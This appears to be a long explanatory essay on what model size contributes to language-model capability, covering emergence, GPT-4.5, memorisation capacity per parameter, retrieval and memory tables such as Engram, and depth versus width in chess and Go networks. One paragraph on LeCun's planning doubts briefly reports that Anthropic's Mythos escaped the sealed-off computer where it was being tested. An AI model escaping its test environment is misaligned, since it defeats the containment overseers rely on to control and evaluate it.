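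This explains many of the jumps, but probably not all. Du and colleagues found that models did no better than guessing on MMLU and school mathematics until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The MMLU threshold remained when they used a smooth measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer. Another smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that this needn't mean the models were getting better at the task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports training small networks on addition from different random starting points. Some networks learned to handle longer numbers and others didn't, with few in between, and this split also remained under a smooth measure. A jump at a certain size may therefore partly reflect chance in a single training run.

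*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve without a minimum number of layers. This is a lower bound on depth, not on parameters, and a model that writes out its reasoning runs through its layers many more times. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that how tests are scored explains some jumps in measured capability but not all, and that nobody yet knows which of the others reflect a real change inside the network.

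Even the real jumps in ability don't establish a minimum size, because smaller models have later matched them. In Wei and colleagues' survey, writing out the steps of a mathematics problem started to help at roughly 70 to 100 billion parameters. VibeThinker-3B now solves problems this way with 3 billion. The jump on the MMLU benchmark appeared at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 70 billion for Chinchilla, and Meta's LLaMA soon beat GPT-3 on it with 13 billion. Wei and colleagues had already written that better data could lower the size at which an ability appears, and that they weren't claiming any ability required a specific scale.

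### GPT-4.5 and "big model smell"

OpenAI came close to testing the effect of size alone in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5. The company called the model its largest so far and had not trained it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI never published the parameter count. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session from February 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said that GPT-4.5 used about ten times the usual amount of training computation. If OpenAI had split that increase evenly between size and text, the model would have been about 3.2 times larger and its size term about a third smaller.

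OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model that did have the reasoning training. The scores are in per cent:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

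GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every area, and by a wide margin on factual knowledge. But on competition mathematics, the small reasoning model scored 50 points higher than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 also cost $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times GPT-4o's price, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July. Many people took this as a sign that making models bigger had stopped working.

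The comparison is too weak to support that reading. GPT-4o is probably much smaller than the original GPT-4, so the size gap between the two models in the table is unknown and could be very large. The models also differ in age, training text and fine-tuning, any of which could have raised or lowered the scores. The o3-mini result shows that reasoning training improves scores on competition mathematics more than size does, but not that size helps little. A more useful experiment would compare GPT-4.5 with a smaller model after giving both the same reasoning training, but OpenAI never published one.

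The larger models of 2026 also had that sort of training, which makes them more useful but harder to draw conclusions from. In April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* described two of them. Anthropic had announced Mythos but given only about 50 partners access, saying it was too dangerous to release publicly. OpenAI was preparing a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as a newly trained base model that would solve much harder problems. Brockman said people talk about "big model smell", by which he meant that a larger model understands what the user wants without the explanation a smaller one needs.

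Many daily users of these models say something similar, and they may well be right. But Brockman was promoting a product that nobody outside the company could try yet. A newly trained base model also has newer training text, design and fine-tuning, all of which could give the same impression.

The advantage of a larger model is hard to confirm in blind tests. OpenAI's testers preferred the larger GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% of everyday questions and 63% of professional ones, a modest preference. When Karpathy posted five pairs of answers without saying which model wrote which, voters on social media preferred GPT-4o's answer in four of them. The poll was informal and covered mostly playful writing, so it is weak evidence. A proper test would be to train a large and a small model on the same text in the same way, then have people use both for real work without knowing which was which.

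### What it costs to halve the error

Ord accepts the scaling laws but finds them discouraging. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that the straight lines in Kaplan's charts are misleading, because the horizontal axis covers many more orders of magnitude than the vertical one. In one chart, the loss falls by half, from 6 to 3, while the computation grows by a factor of a million. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the computation needed rises with the 20th power of accuracy and the number of parameters with the 13th. Doubling accuracy would then take more than 8,000 times as many parameters. Researchers in most of computer science would consider a method that scaled like this a failure. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers have achieved one such halving of the loss and might conceivably manage another, but that a third is probably out of reach.

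Ord's arithmetic is right, but it makes more sense to halve only the part of the loss that a better model could remove. The total loss also includes E, which no network could remove. If Kaplan's text had a floor anywhere near the refitted 1.82, no amount of computation could bring the loss from 3 down to 1.5. With Besiroglu and colleagues' values, halving the size term takes about 7 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 7 times as much text. Together that is about 50 times the computation, far less than Ord's factor of a million. It is still a large increase, and each halving removes less loss than the one before.

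A small reduction in error can also be worth a great deal. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes this point about computation spent on answering: a $100,000 query would be a bargain if it solved a research problem that a $100 query couldn't. Ord largely agrees, saying that real-world benefits may grow much faster than measured quality, which would explain why companies keep paying. The figures from 2026 fit that so far. Big Technology reported in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, more than three times its level at the end of 2025. Better training methods and more reasoning must account for some of that growth, so it doesn't show what the extra parameters alone were worth.

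In the February 2026 discussion, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as the main training run, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Another year of strong results therefore doesn't refute his argument, which is about how long companies can keep improving models by increasing reinforcement learning.

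### Small models that beat big ones

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that size has become a poor guide to performance. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. She also thinks that networks waste most of their parameters. In a 2013 experiment, researchers predicted over 95% of a network's parameters from the rest without losing any accuracy. Developers can also often delete many parameters after training, though they usually can't get the same result by training the smaller network from the start. Hooker suspects that large networks use much of their capacity to learn rare cases by brute force.

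The results of 2026 mostly support her in comparisons between models of different ages. Examples include VibeThinker-3B and the rapid rise in test scores among models of a given size. But a new small model beating an old large one mainly shows that training has improved. When developers use the new training on a large model too, the large model generally wins, as V4-Pro does against V4-Flash on knowledge and long tasks.

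Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations, including meetings, medical consultations and customer service calls, a task much closer to office work than solving olympiad problems. Small models that reasoned first included about as many of the key facts as large models that didn't, so reasoning can make up for a good deal of missing size. DeepSeek-R1 included 72% of the key facts, compared with 60% for DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size but answers directly. Large reasoning models still did best, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that scale "remains the decisive factor" for all-round performance.

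That conclusion is a little strong. The study's small group includes models such as GPT-5-mini, whose size OpenAI doesn't publish, and GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11 points on key facts even though both counted as large. Size isn't the only thing that separates these models, but the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that size has stopped mattering.

Hooker's point about waste is more important for minimum size. If most of a finished network's parameters are redundant, the smallest network that could do the same work may be far smaller than any that developers have managed to train directly. But there is a limit to how far networks can shrink, because Li found that networks of a given size have not got any better at storing rare facts.

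### What size might never supply

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack essential abilities, including understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that enlarging them won't help. He supported part of this argument with a calculation in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A language model of the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes. By this estimate, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the model, nearly all of it about how the world looks and moves.

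If LeCun is right, enlarging a network trained on text only helps it learn more from the wrong kind of data. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens for V4-Pro narrow the gap to about fifteenfold, but they are still text. One objection is that children born blind miss almost all of this visual data and still grow up to think, plan and hold down jobs. Video is also extremely repetitive, so a learner may get much less from a byte of it than from a byte of text. LeCun replies that a learner needs the repetition, because it can only discover regularities in data that has some.

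LeCun's doubts about planning have held up less well. Big Technology recounts an episode from Anthropic's report on Mythos in which the model escaped the sealed-off computer where it was running a test. Escaping a secured system takes a series of steps that depend on each other, so it is hard to maintain that language models can't plan. But this is one anecdote from the model's developer, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the ability came from the model's size. LeCun has a stronger case on lasting memory, since extra parameters don't by themselves let a model keep what it learns during use.

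In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that they measure text prediction rather than comprehension. He expected neural networks to keep making things up and failing at unfamiliar problems until developers combined them with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. His prediction of a wall looks poor in 2026, because leading models now get nearly every LSAT question right, and those questions test the sort of careful reasoning that he said was missing.

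He has a stronger case when he says that models make things up. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 96.4% of the statements in GPT-5's summaries were true to the conversation, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4o, which is a year older. That difference is too small to mean anything. Several models did slightly worse on this measure when they reasoned first. Models released after 2025 may have improved, but an error rate of 3 or 4 statements in a hundred is a serious problem in a medical note.

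Marcus also says some recent successes prove his point, because many leading systems now write and run ordinary computer programs while they work, and a program is the kind of explicit rule he had in mind. His critics credit the network, since it writes the programs. Either way, some of the ability people attribute to a very large model may come from its tools, which a smaller network could also use.

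## How much of a network's size goes to memory, and can memory be kept outside it?

A search engine is one of those tools, but it can replace only the parameters that store facts. Those parameters are hard to count directly because a network doesn't keep its facts in one place. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) mention in *Physics of Language Models* that removing the last layer of a network near its storage capacity can destroy much more than that layer's share of what the network has memorised. Researchers have instead measured how much a network can store in total, and have built networks that keep some of their knowledge in a separate table or a library of text.

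### How much a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much networks store by training them only on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and wrote biographies that stated these facts in varied wording. Because the facts were random, a network could not infer them, and the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn. Specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and specifying all of a person's facts takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

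For each fact, they compared this with how unsure the trained network still was:

bits stored = log₂(number of possibilities) − bits of uncertainty left.

A network that always names the right university has stored all 8.2 bits. If it has only narrowed the choice to two equally likely universities, it has stored 7.2 bits, because one bit of uncertainty is left. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for everybody, ignoring the filler words in the biographies, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

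The networks tested had 1 million to 500 million parameters. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the fullest networks held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. The number and width of the layers hardly affected capacity. With only 100 presentations of each fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure using random data. They trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so every string contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured the amount stored as the number of bits saved by using the network to encode the strings. As they added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of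 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

Several differences between the experiments probably explain the gap. The biography networks also had to learn English sentences, which used capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li didn't count. Those networks could answer questions about the facts, while Morris and colleagues only needed theirs to predict the strings. They also trained their networks for much longer. A network with 7 million parameters is full after about 35,000 strings, and their training schedule would have shown it each string nearly 60,000 times.

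*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with another kind of random data, random labels, and found that networks memorised about 0.8 bits per parameter. Two bits per parameter is the most useful figure here because it comes from facts that a person could ask about, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two for a real model.

### Fitting a person's memory into a network

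At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 3 billion parameters can hold 6 billion bits, or 0.75 GB, and one with a trillion can hold 250 GB. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They counted about 20 billion words in these sources but guessed how many bits of knowledge the words contain.

The same conversion works for the estimates of human memory by Landauer and Byrnes:

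| Estimate of what a person remembers | Parameters at 1 bit each | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion bits (Landauer) | 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.3 billion |
| 10 GB (Byrnes, 2023) | 80 billion | 40 billion | 22 billion |
| 100 GB (Byrnes's revised limit) | 800 billion | 400 billion | 220 billion |

Even the largest figure in the table is well below Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters. If the conversion is right, the leading open models have room for everything a person remembers. Karpathy's billion-parameter core would need half its parameters to store the amount of memory Landauer estimated, and it would be too small for either of Byrnes's estimates.

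The conversion could fail because it assumes that training presents every fact about a thousand times, and most facts on the internet are much rarer than that. It also assumes clean data. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of people who hardly ever came up again, the network stored 20 times less about the people in the useful biographies, even though training still presented each of their facts 100 times. This supports Karpathy's complaint that junk uses up a network's capacity. But putting a special marker in front of the useful biographies, much as a web address might mark text from Wikipedia, cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

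Storing the parameters in fewer bits can also reduce capacity. Rounding the trained networks to 8 bits per parameter did no harm, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, a 3-billion-parameter model would take up 1.5 GB and hold about 0.26 GB of facts, compared with 0.75 GB at 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest rounding during training instead, which might avoid some of this loss.

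A more serious problem is that the human and network figures measure different things. Landauer's and Byrnes's estimates cover real knowledge, which has patterns that let a network store it in less space than random facts. On the other hand, the conversion assumes every parameter stores facts, leaving none for language or reasoning. It also extrapolates from networks of up to 500 million parameters to networks thousands of times larger.

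### Is the rest of the network memory as well?

Large networks can't be storing their training text word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per token, so most of what it learned must be patterns that many passages share. In their experiments with real text, networks memorised individual passages until they were full and only then began to predict new text better. One explanation they mention is that a full network has to share information between examples, which forces it to generalise. That would support Karpathy's case for small networks, though Gwern's proposal relies on a much larger network also learning to generalise.

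But a trillion parameters can store over 100 times as much as Allen-Zhu and Li think Wikipedia and the textbooks contain. Some of that room clearly goes to obscure facts, since Li found that recall of them keeps rising with size. He also found that in mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicts this recall better than the active number does. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li's network with 32 experts used under 9% of its parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than a dense one. Experts that are inactive most of the time are therefore good at storing facts, and the trillions of parameters in today's sparse models may serve largely as memory.

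If so, developers should be able to move much of that memory into something simpler than a neural network without losing the ability to reason, and several groups have tried to do this.

### A library of text

Goedecke uses an everyday example to argue for keeping facts outside the network. A model picking out the most important email in someone's inbox doesn't need to know the order of the kings of England, yet a dense model uses the parameters that store it for every token. If an email does mention a king, fetching a short summary is far more efficient than storing every such fact in the network.

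*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, an early system of this kind. RETRO processes text in pieces of 64 tokens. An older language model called BERT turns each piece into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and a search program finds the passages in a database whose numbers are most similar. Each passage comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. RETRO reads the passages and these following tokens through extra attention layers while it predicts the next piece. Searching a database of two trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds.

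Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO with ordinary networks of the same sizes, from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding the database improved text prediction about as much as making the network ten times larger. On the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, RETRO did about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth as many parameters. Because the database can contain passages that closely resemble the test text, the researchers removed the closest matches from the training data. They concluded that some of RETRO's improvement came from copying, but that it also used the passages in more general ways.

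Giving every network the same library improved the largest about as much as the smallest. This counts against the idea that size only adds storage. If the large networks had been ahead just because they had memorised more text, the shared library should have helped the small ones catch up. However, the test covered only text prediction, and the largest network had only 7 billion parameters.

Most current systems use a simpler method, in which the model writes a search query, an ordinary search engine runs it, and the results go into the model's input. This works with any model and any source, and a correction to the source takes effect at once. But the model has to choose when to search and what for, whereas RETRO looks for similar passages automatically.

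### A table the network learns to use

A trained memory layer stores lists of numbers instead of text. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), Berges, Oğuz and colleagues replaced a few of a network's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its parameters, with large tables of paired keys and values. At each token, the network produces a query, finds the keys most similar to it, and adds a weighted mix of their values to its calculation. Training adjusts the keys and values along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to decide what goes into the table.

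Comparing a query with 16 million keys at every token would be far too slow. Berges and colleagues avoid this with a method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). They split the query in half and compare each half with its own list of 4,096 half-keys. Each full key is a pair of half-keys, one from each list, so about 8,000 comparisons cover all 16 million keys.

They added up to 128 billion parameters of memory to a network with 1.3 billion, which barely changed the arithmetic per token. They then compared it with Meta's Llama 2 7B, a dense model trained on twice as much text with ten times the computation:

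| Test | 1.3B alone | 1.3B with 128B of memory | Llama 2 7B | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia | 32.6 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 94% |
| Natural Questions, questions typed into Google | 7.8 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 75% |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 13.9 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 59% |

The memory table helped most on questions that a single fact can answer and least on those that require combining facts, as in HotpotQA. Quadrupling the memory from 32 to 128 billion parameters still raised the trivia score by more than three points, but the HotpotQA score stopped rising. The smaller network needed about 20 times as many parameters in total as Llama 2 7B to come close to its performance, though the extra parameters add little computation.

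With a stronger base network of 8 billion parameters, 64 billion parameters of memory raised the trivia score from 63.6 to 68.2 and the score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, from 59.7 to 63.0. The score on one programming test rose by about two points, and the score on another fell by two. Replacing more than about three of the feed-forward layers made the networks worse, so the table could do only part of what those layers do.

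### Engram

The most interesting results come from Engram, a simpler kind of table that Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens of the text into positions in a large table, and retrieves the lists of numbers stored there. The network compares these lists with what it has already computed about the context, adds them to its calculation if they fit, and mostly ignores them if they don't.

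A table can supply the meaning of a whole phrase near the start of a network, which would otherwise build it up over several layers. When an ordinary network processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first layers treat "Wales" as a country, later ones connect it with a royal title, and the network identifies the person only at about the sixth layer.

Cheng and colleagues trained two networks on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 26.7 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. In the other, they removed 17 of each layer's 72 selectable experts and used the space for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram table. The scores are in per cent:

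| Test | Without Engram | With Engram | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| PopQA, facts of varying obscurity | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | +3.0 |

So reasoning improved at least as much as recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers no longer having to piece together names and stock phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. They found that the output of the fifth layer in the Engram network most resembles that of roughly the twelfth layer in the comparison network.

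These are the developers' own results on fairly small networks, and some of the differences are slight. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a difference of three points is about five problems. A larger version with 18.5 billion parameters of memory improved further on BBH and PopQA, but its programming score fell back to 38.4 and its mathematics score didn't improve.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished network. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, stayed at 81% to 93%. The network had learned to work with the table, so removing it probably does more harm than never having had it, but the difference between the two kinds of test is still large. The ordinary network did almost as well on trivia without any table, so Engram mostly moved facts from the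 experts into the table and added little factual knowledge.

Moving memorized information into a lookup table makes it much cheaper to store, because the table can sit in the computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics chip. The text alone determines which entries the network will need, so the computer can fetch them in advance. In one test, a 100-billion-parameter table stored this way slowed an 8-billion-parameter network by less than 3%. DeepSeek has since built lookup memory into a large model, V4.1-Flash.

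Engram also gives a rough idea of how much memory can be moved from a network into a table. With the total size fixed, networks predicted text best when 20% to 25% of their inactive parameters were in the table. They did about as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model when the table took about 60%, and got worse beyond that. A table of phrases can't adapt its output to a new problem, so it can't replace the experts entirely. The 20% to 25% figure doesn't measure how much of a network is memory, because the remaining experts store facts too.

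### Long texts and written notes

A model can also use information in its context, the text it is currently processing, which might include a contract or manual that was not in its training data. Context has become a practical form of memory now that models such as V4.1-Flash can cheaply process a million tokens.

The memory provided by a million-token context is still small compared with a person's. A model with a loss of 2 needs about 3 bits to encode each token of ordinary text, so a million tokens contain about 3 million bits. At Landauer's estimate of two bits a second, a person would retain that much in about 25 days of waking life. The model can access all of it exactly, which no person can, but loses it when the session ends.

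A model can't always make good use of a fact in its context. Cheng and colleagues tested an ordinary network and an Engram network on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Both found a single planted item almost every time. With several items to find, the ordinary network scored 84% and the Engram network 97%. But both scored below 6% at listing the most common words in a long text. These were small networks, and the leading models of 2026 are surely better, but finding a fact is a different ability from combining facts from all over a text.

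An agent that works for longer than its context allows can write notes. Before the context fills up, the model saves a summary of its work and findings to a file, which it reads when it resumes. Programming agents commonly keep a file like this for each project. Notes have no practical size limit and survive from one session to the next. However, they hold only what the model selected and could put into words, and reading good notes on a skill such as negotiation isn't enough to make the reader good at it.

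### What looking things up can't replace

A model has to know enough to look for the right thing. A lawyer who remembers that California refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses will check which state a contract falls under, but one who has never heard of the rule has no reason to check. The small Llama model in Frigo and colleagues' tests failed even earlier, because it never opened a file.

The automatic systems avoid part of this problem. Engram consults its table at every token, whether or not the network has detected a need to, but it matches only short, exact phrases. A memory layer searches using the network's internal state, so it can in principle connect two things that share no words. In both cases the knowledge is still part of the trained model. Developers can now store and fetch that knowledge with few resources, but they haven't found a way to do without it.

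A document in a text store can also influence only what the model computes after retrieving it, whereas knowledge in the parameters can influence every forward pass, including those in which the model is interpreting the problem. The HotpotQA results fit Goedecke's doubt that reasoning can be separated from knowledge, since a huge memory helped less with combining facts than with recalling them. Engram is evidence that the two can be separated, because moving stock phrases into a table improved reasoning. Quite possibly, names and dates can easily be moved out of the network, while the knowledge a model uses to identify what matters can't.

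None of these methods lets a model learn from experience the way an employee does. A bigger library wouldn't have raised GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Continuing to train a model on a record of its experiences might leave it able to quote the record but do little else with it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, it took hundreds of presentations to store a fact efficiently, and the wording had to vary. Networks trained on only one wording of each biography could recite it but could answer almost no questions about it, even after training on similar questions about other people.

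Developers could have a model rewrite each new experience many times before training on it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that 40 rewrites of each biography took up hardly any more room in the network than one. New training can also damage what a network already knows. Berges and colleagues hope memory layers will reduce this damage, since each new fact would change only a few entries in a very large table, but they didn't test this in their paper.

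## What does a larger network add to intuition?

A model that answers without writing out intermediate steps has one forward pass to use what it has learned, and its number of layers limits how much it can work out in that pass. A developer can make a network deeper by adding layers or wider by having each layer pass more numbers to the next, and the two changes affect intuition differently.

### Deep networks and wide ones

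Each layer acts once per pass and works from the results of the layer before it. Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups on a table, describes each rearrangement, and asks for the final order. The obvious method is to update the order after every rearrangement, and a network using it would need at least one layer per update. Extra width wouldn't help, because the tenth update can't start before the ninth has finished. Width lets a layer do more at once, such as checking a contract for hundreds of familiar patterns.

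Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a general version of this for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems that take a fixed number of rounds of counting and comparing, however much work each round does in parallel. If some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true, no such network can solve every system of linear equations or every planning problem in one pass. The proof applies only to sufficiently long problems, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that short ones may still be easy. It also doesn't apply when a model reads back its own output, because each token it writes starts another pass.

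A faster way to track the cups is to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements then take about ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this method with about four layers per round. By their formula, the 32 layers of a small Llama model are enough for about 100 rearrangements, and the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter version for about 440,000.

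That is what the layers could do with ideal parameters, which training may not find. So they also trained networks on a version of the cup problem and recorded the longest sequence each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The lines they fitted to the results give these figures (the parameter counts use Kaplan and colleagues' formula):

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Rearrangements tracked |
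|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 19 million | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 75 million | 30 |
| 24 | 512 | 75 million | about 310 |

The two 75-million-parameter networks differ only in shape, but the deeper one follows a sequence ten times as long. Doubling the length of the sequence takes about five more layers, while doubling the network's width adds only about seven rearrangements. A six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to reach 310 rearrangements, if the fitted line held that far.

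The cup problem is an extreme case because every step depends on the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal say that width may matter more for problems that need a lot of knowledge or split easily into parts. Developers also seem to have favoured width. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but only 61 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, so a single pass through it has fewer successive steps. Most of the growth since 2020 has therefore gone into what a network can recognise or recall in parallel.

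### Go and chess without search

Researchers can measure a board-game program's intuition separately from its planning by switching off its search. They usually report playing strength as an Elo rating. A player rated 200 above an opponent should score about 75% of the points in their games.

AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, learned the game of Go by playing 29 million games against itself. In one pass, its network turns a board position into a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these guesses to explore possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected, so the network gradually learns to find by intuition moves that first took a long search.

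Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave the network a rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. An earlier version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015, scored 3,144 in the same tournament with search. The new network's intuition was therefore nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional. But by the Elo formula, the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. (The true figure could be quite different, since nobody plays enough games to check a gap that large.)

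AlphaGo Zero was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. People learn ladders early because each move is forced and easy to find. But the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, so a player has to follow the whole sequence to know who wins. The sequence is long and each step depends on the ones before it, which may be why the network had difficulty with them.

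Silver and colleagues also trained a network with half as many layers, but for 3 days instead of 40, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a cleaner comparison in chess, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish, a very strong chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position from 10 million human games. They then trained transformers of three sizes to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a network rates each legal move in a separate pass, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the highest-rated one without searching through the opponent's replies.

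| Parameters | Rating in a tournament of programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 2,299 | 95.4% |

All three networks learned from the same positions, so this is good evidence that a larger network makes better first guesses. Solving a puzzle takes a sequence of correct moves, and the largest network failed fewer than half as many puzzles as the smallest. Memorising positions can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The returns shrink quickly, though. Enlarging the network 15-fold, from 9 to 136 million parameters, added 234 points, or about 60 for each doubling, and the last doubling added 40.

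The largest network earned a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings aren't directly comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

Two of the network's other weaknesses come from its setup. Its only input is the current board, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It also tends to have trouble finishing games it is winning easily. If one move forces checkmate in three and another in five, both get the top rating, and the network may switch between plans at every turn until it draws or even loses, because it keeps no record of its plan from one move to the next. A person who relied only on first impressions might have the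 same trouble finishing a project. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the network's problem by letting Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions, so the rating from games against humans reflects a little help from another program.

They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. A small network solved 79.5% of the puzzles in a test set with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% again with 32. The networks with 2 and 4 layers did far worse. So chess intuition needs some depth, but past a certain point, narrowing the layers to add more of them cancels out the benefit of the extra depth.

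Intuition can also cover judgements that seem to need planning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a 240-million-parameter network from the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. One of the paper's examples is a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out forever because the stronger side has no way in. The network found the only move that draws and correctly rated the position as a draw. Looking further ahead often doesn't help a program with a fortress, because nothing ever changes, but a network can learn to recognise one.

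BT4, another network from the same project, has only 15 layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, using a single pass per move, won all five games against a person rated above 2,100. Five games is a tiny sample, but using a single pass per move is a purer test of intuition than Ruoss and colleagues' method of rating the legal moves one by one.

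### A rule for strength and size

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for a scaling law in simpler games. They used AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero's method, to train hundreds of small networks to play Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. If one player's network has N₁ parameters and the other's has N₂, the first player's expected score is

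1 ÷ (1 + (N₂/N₁)^α),

where α is 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent should therefore score about 65%, and one with ten times as many should score about 88%. In Elo terms, each doubling adds about 105 points. The rule held until the networks were close to perfect play, after which extra parameters had nothing left to improve. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later found the same kind of relation in Oware and checkers, in some cases over only part of the range.

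Every player in the first study had the same search budget of 300 steps per move, so the larger networks' advantage must have come from the guesses they fed into the search. But when Neumann and Gros compared the networks' outputs with the answers from a program that solves the games, they found that the errors were a poor predictor of playing strength. A network's average accuracy over many positions may be a poor measure of whether it gets the important ones right.

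### Mathematics without written steps

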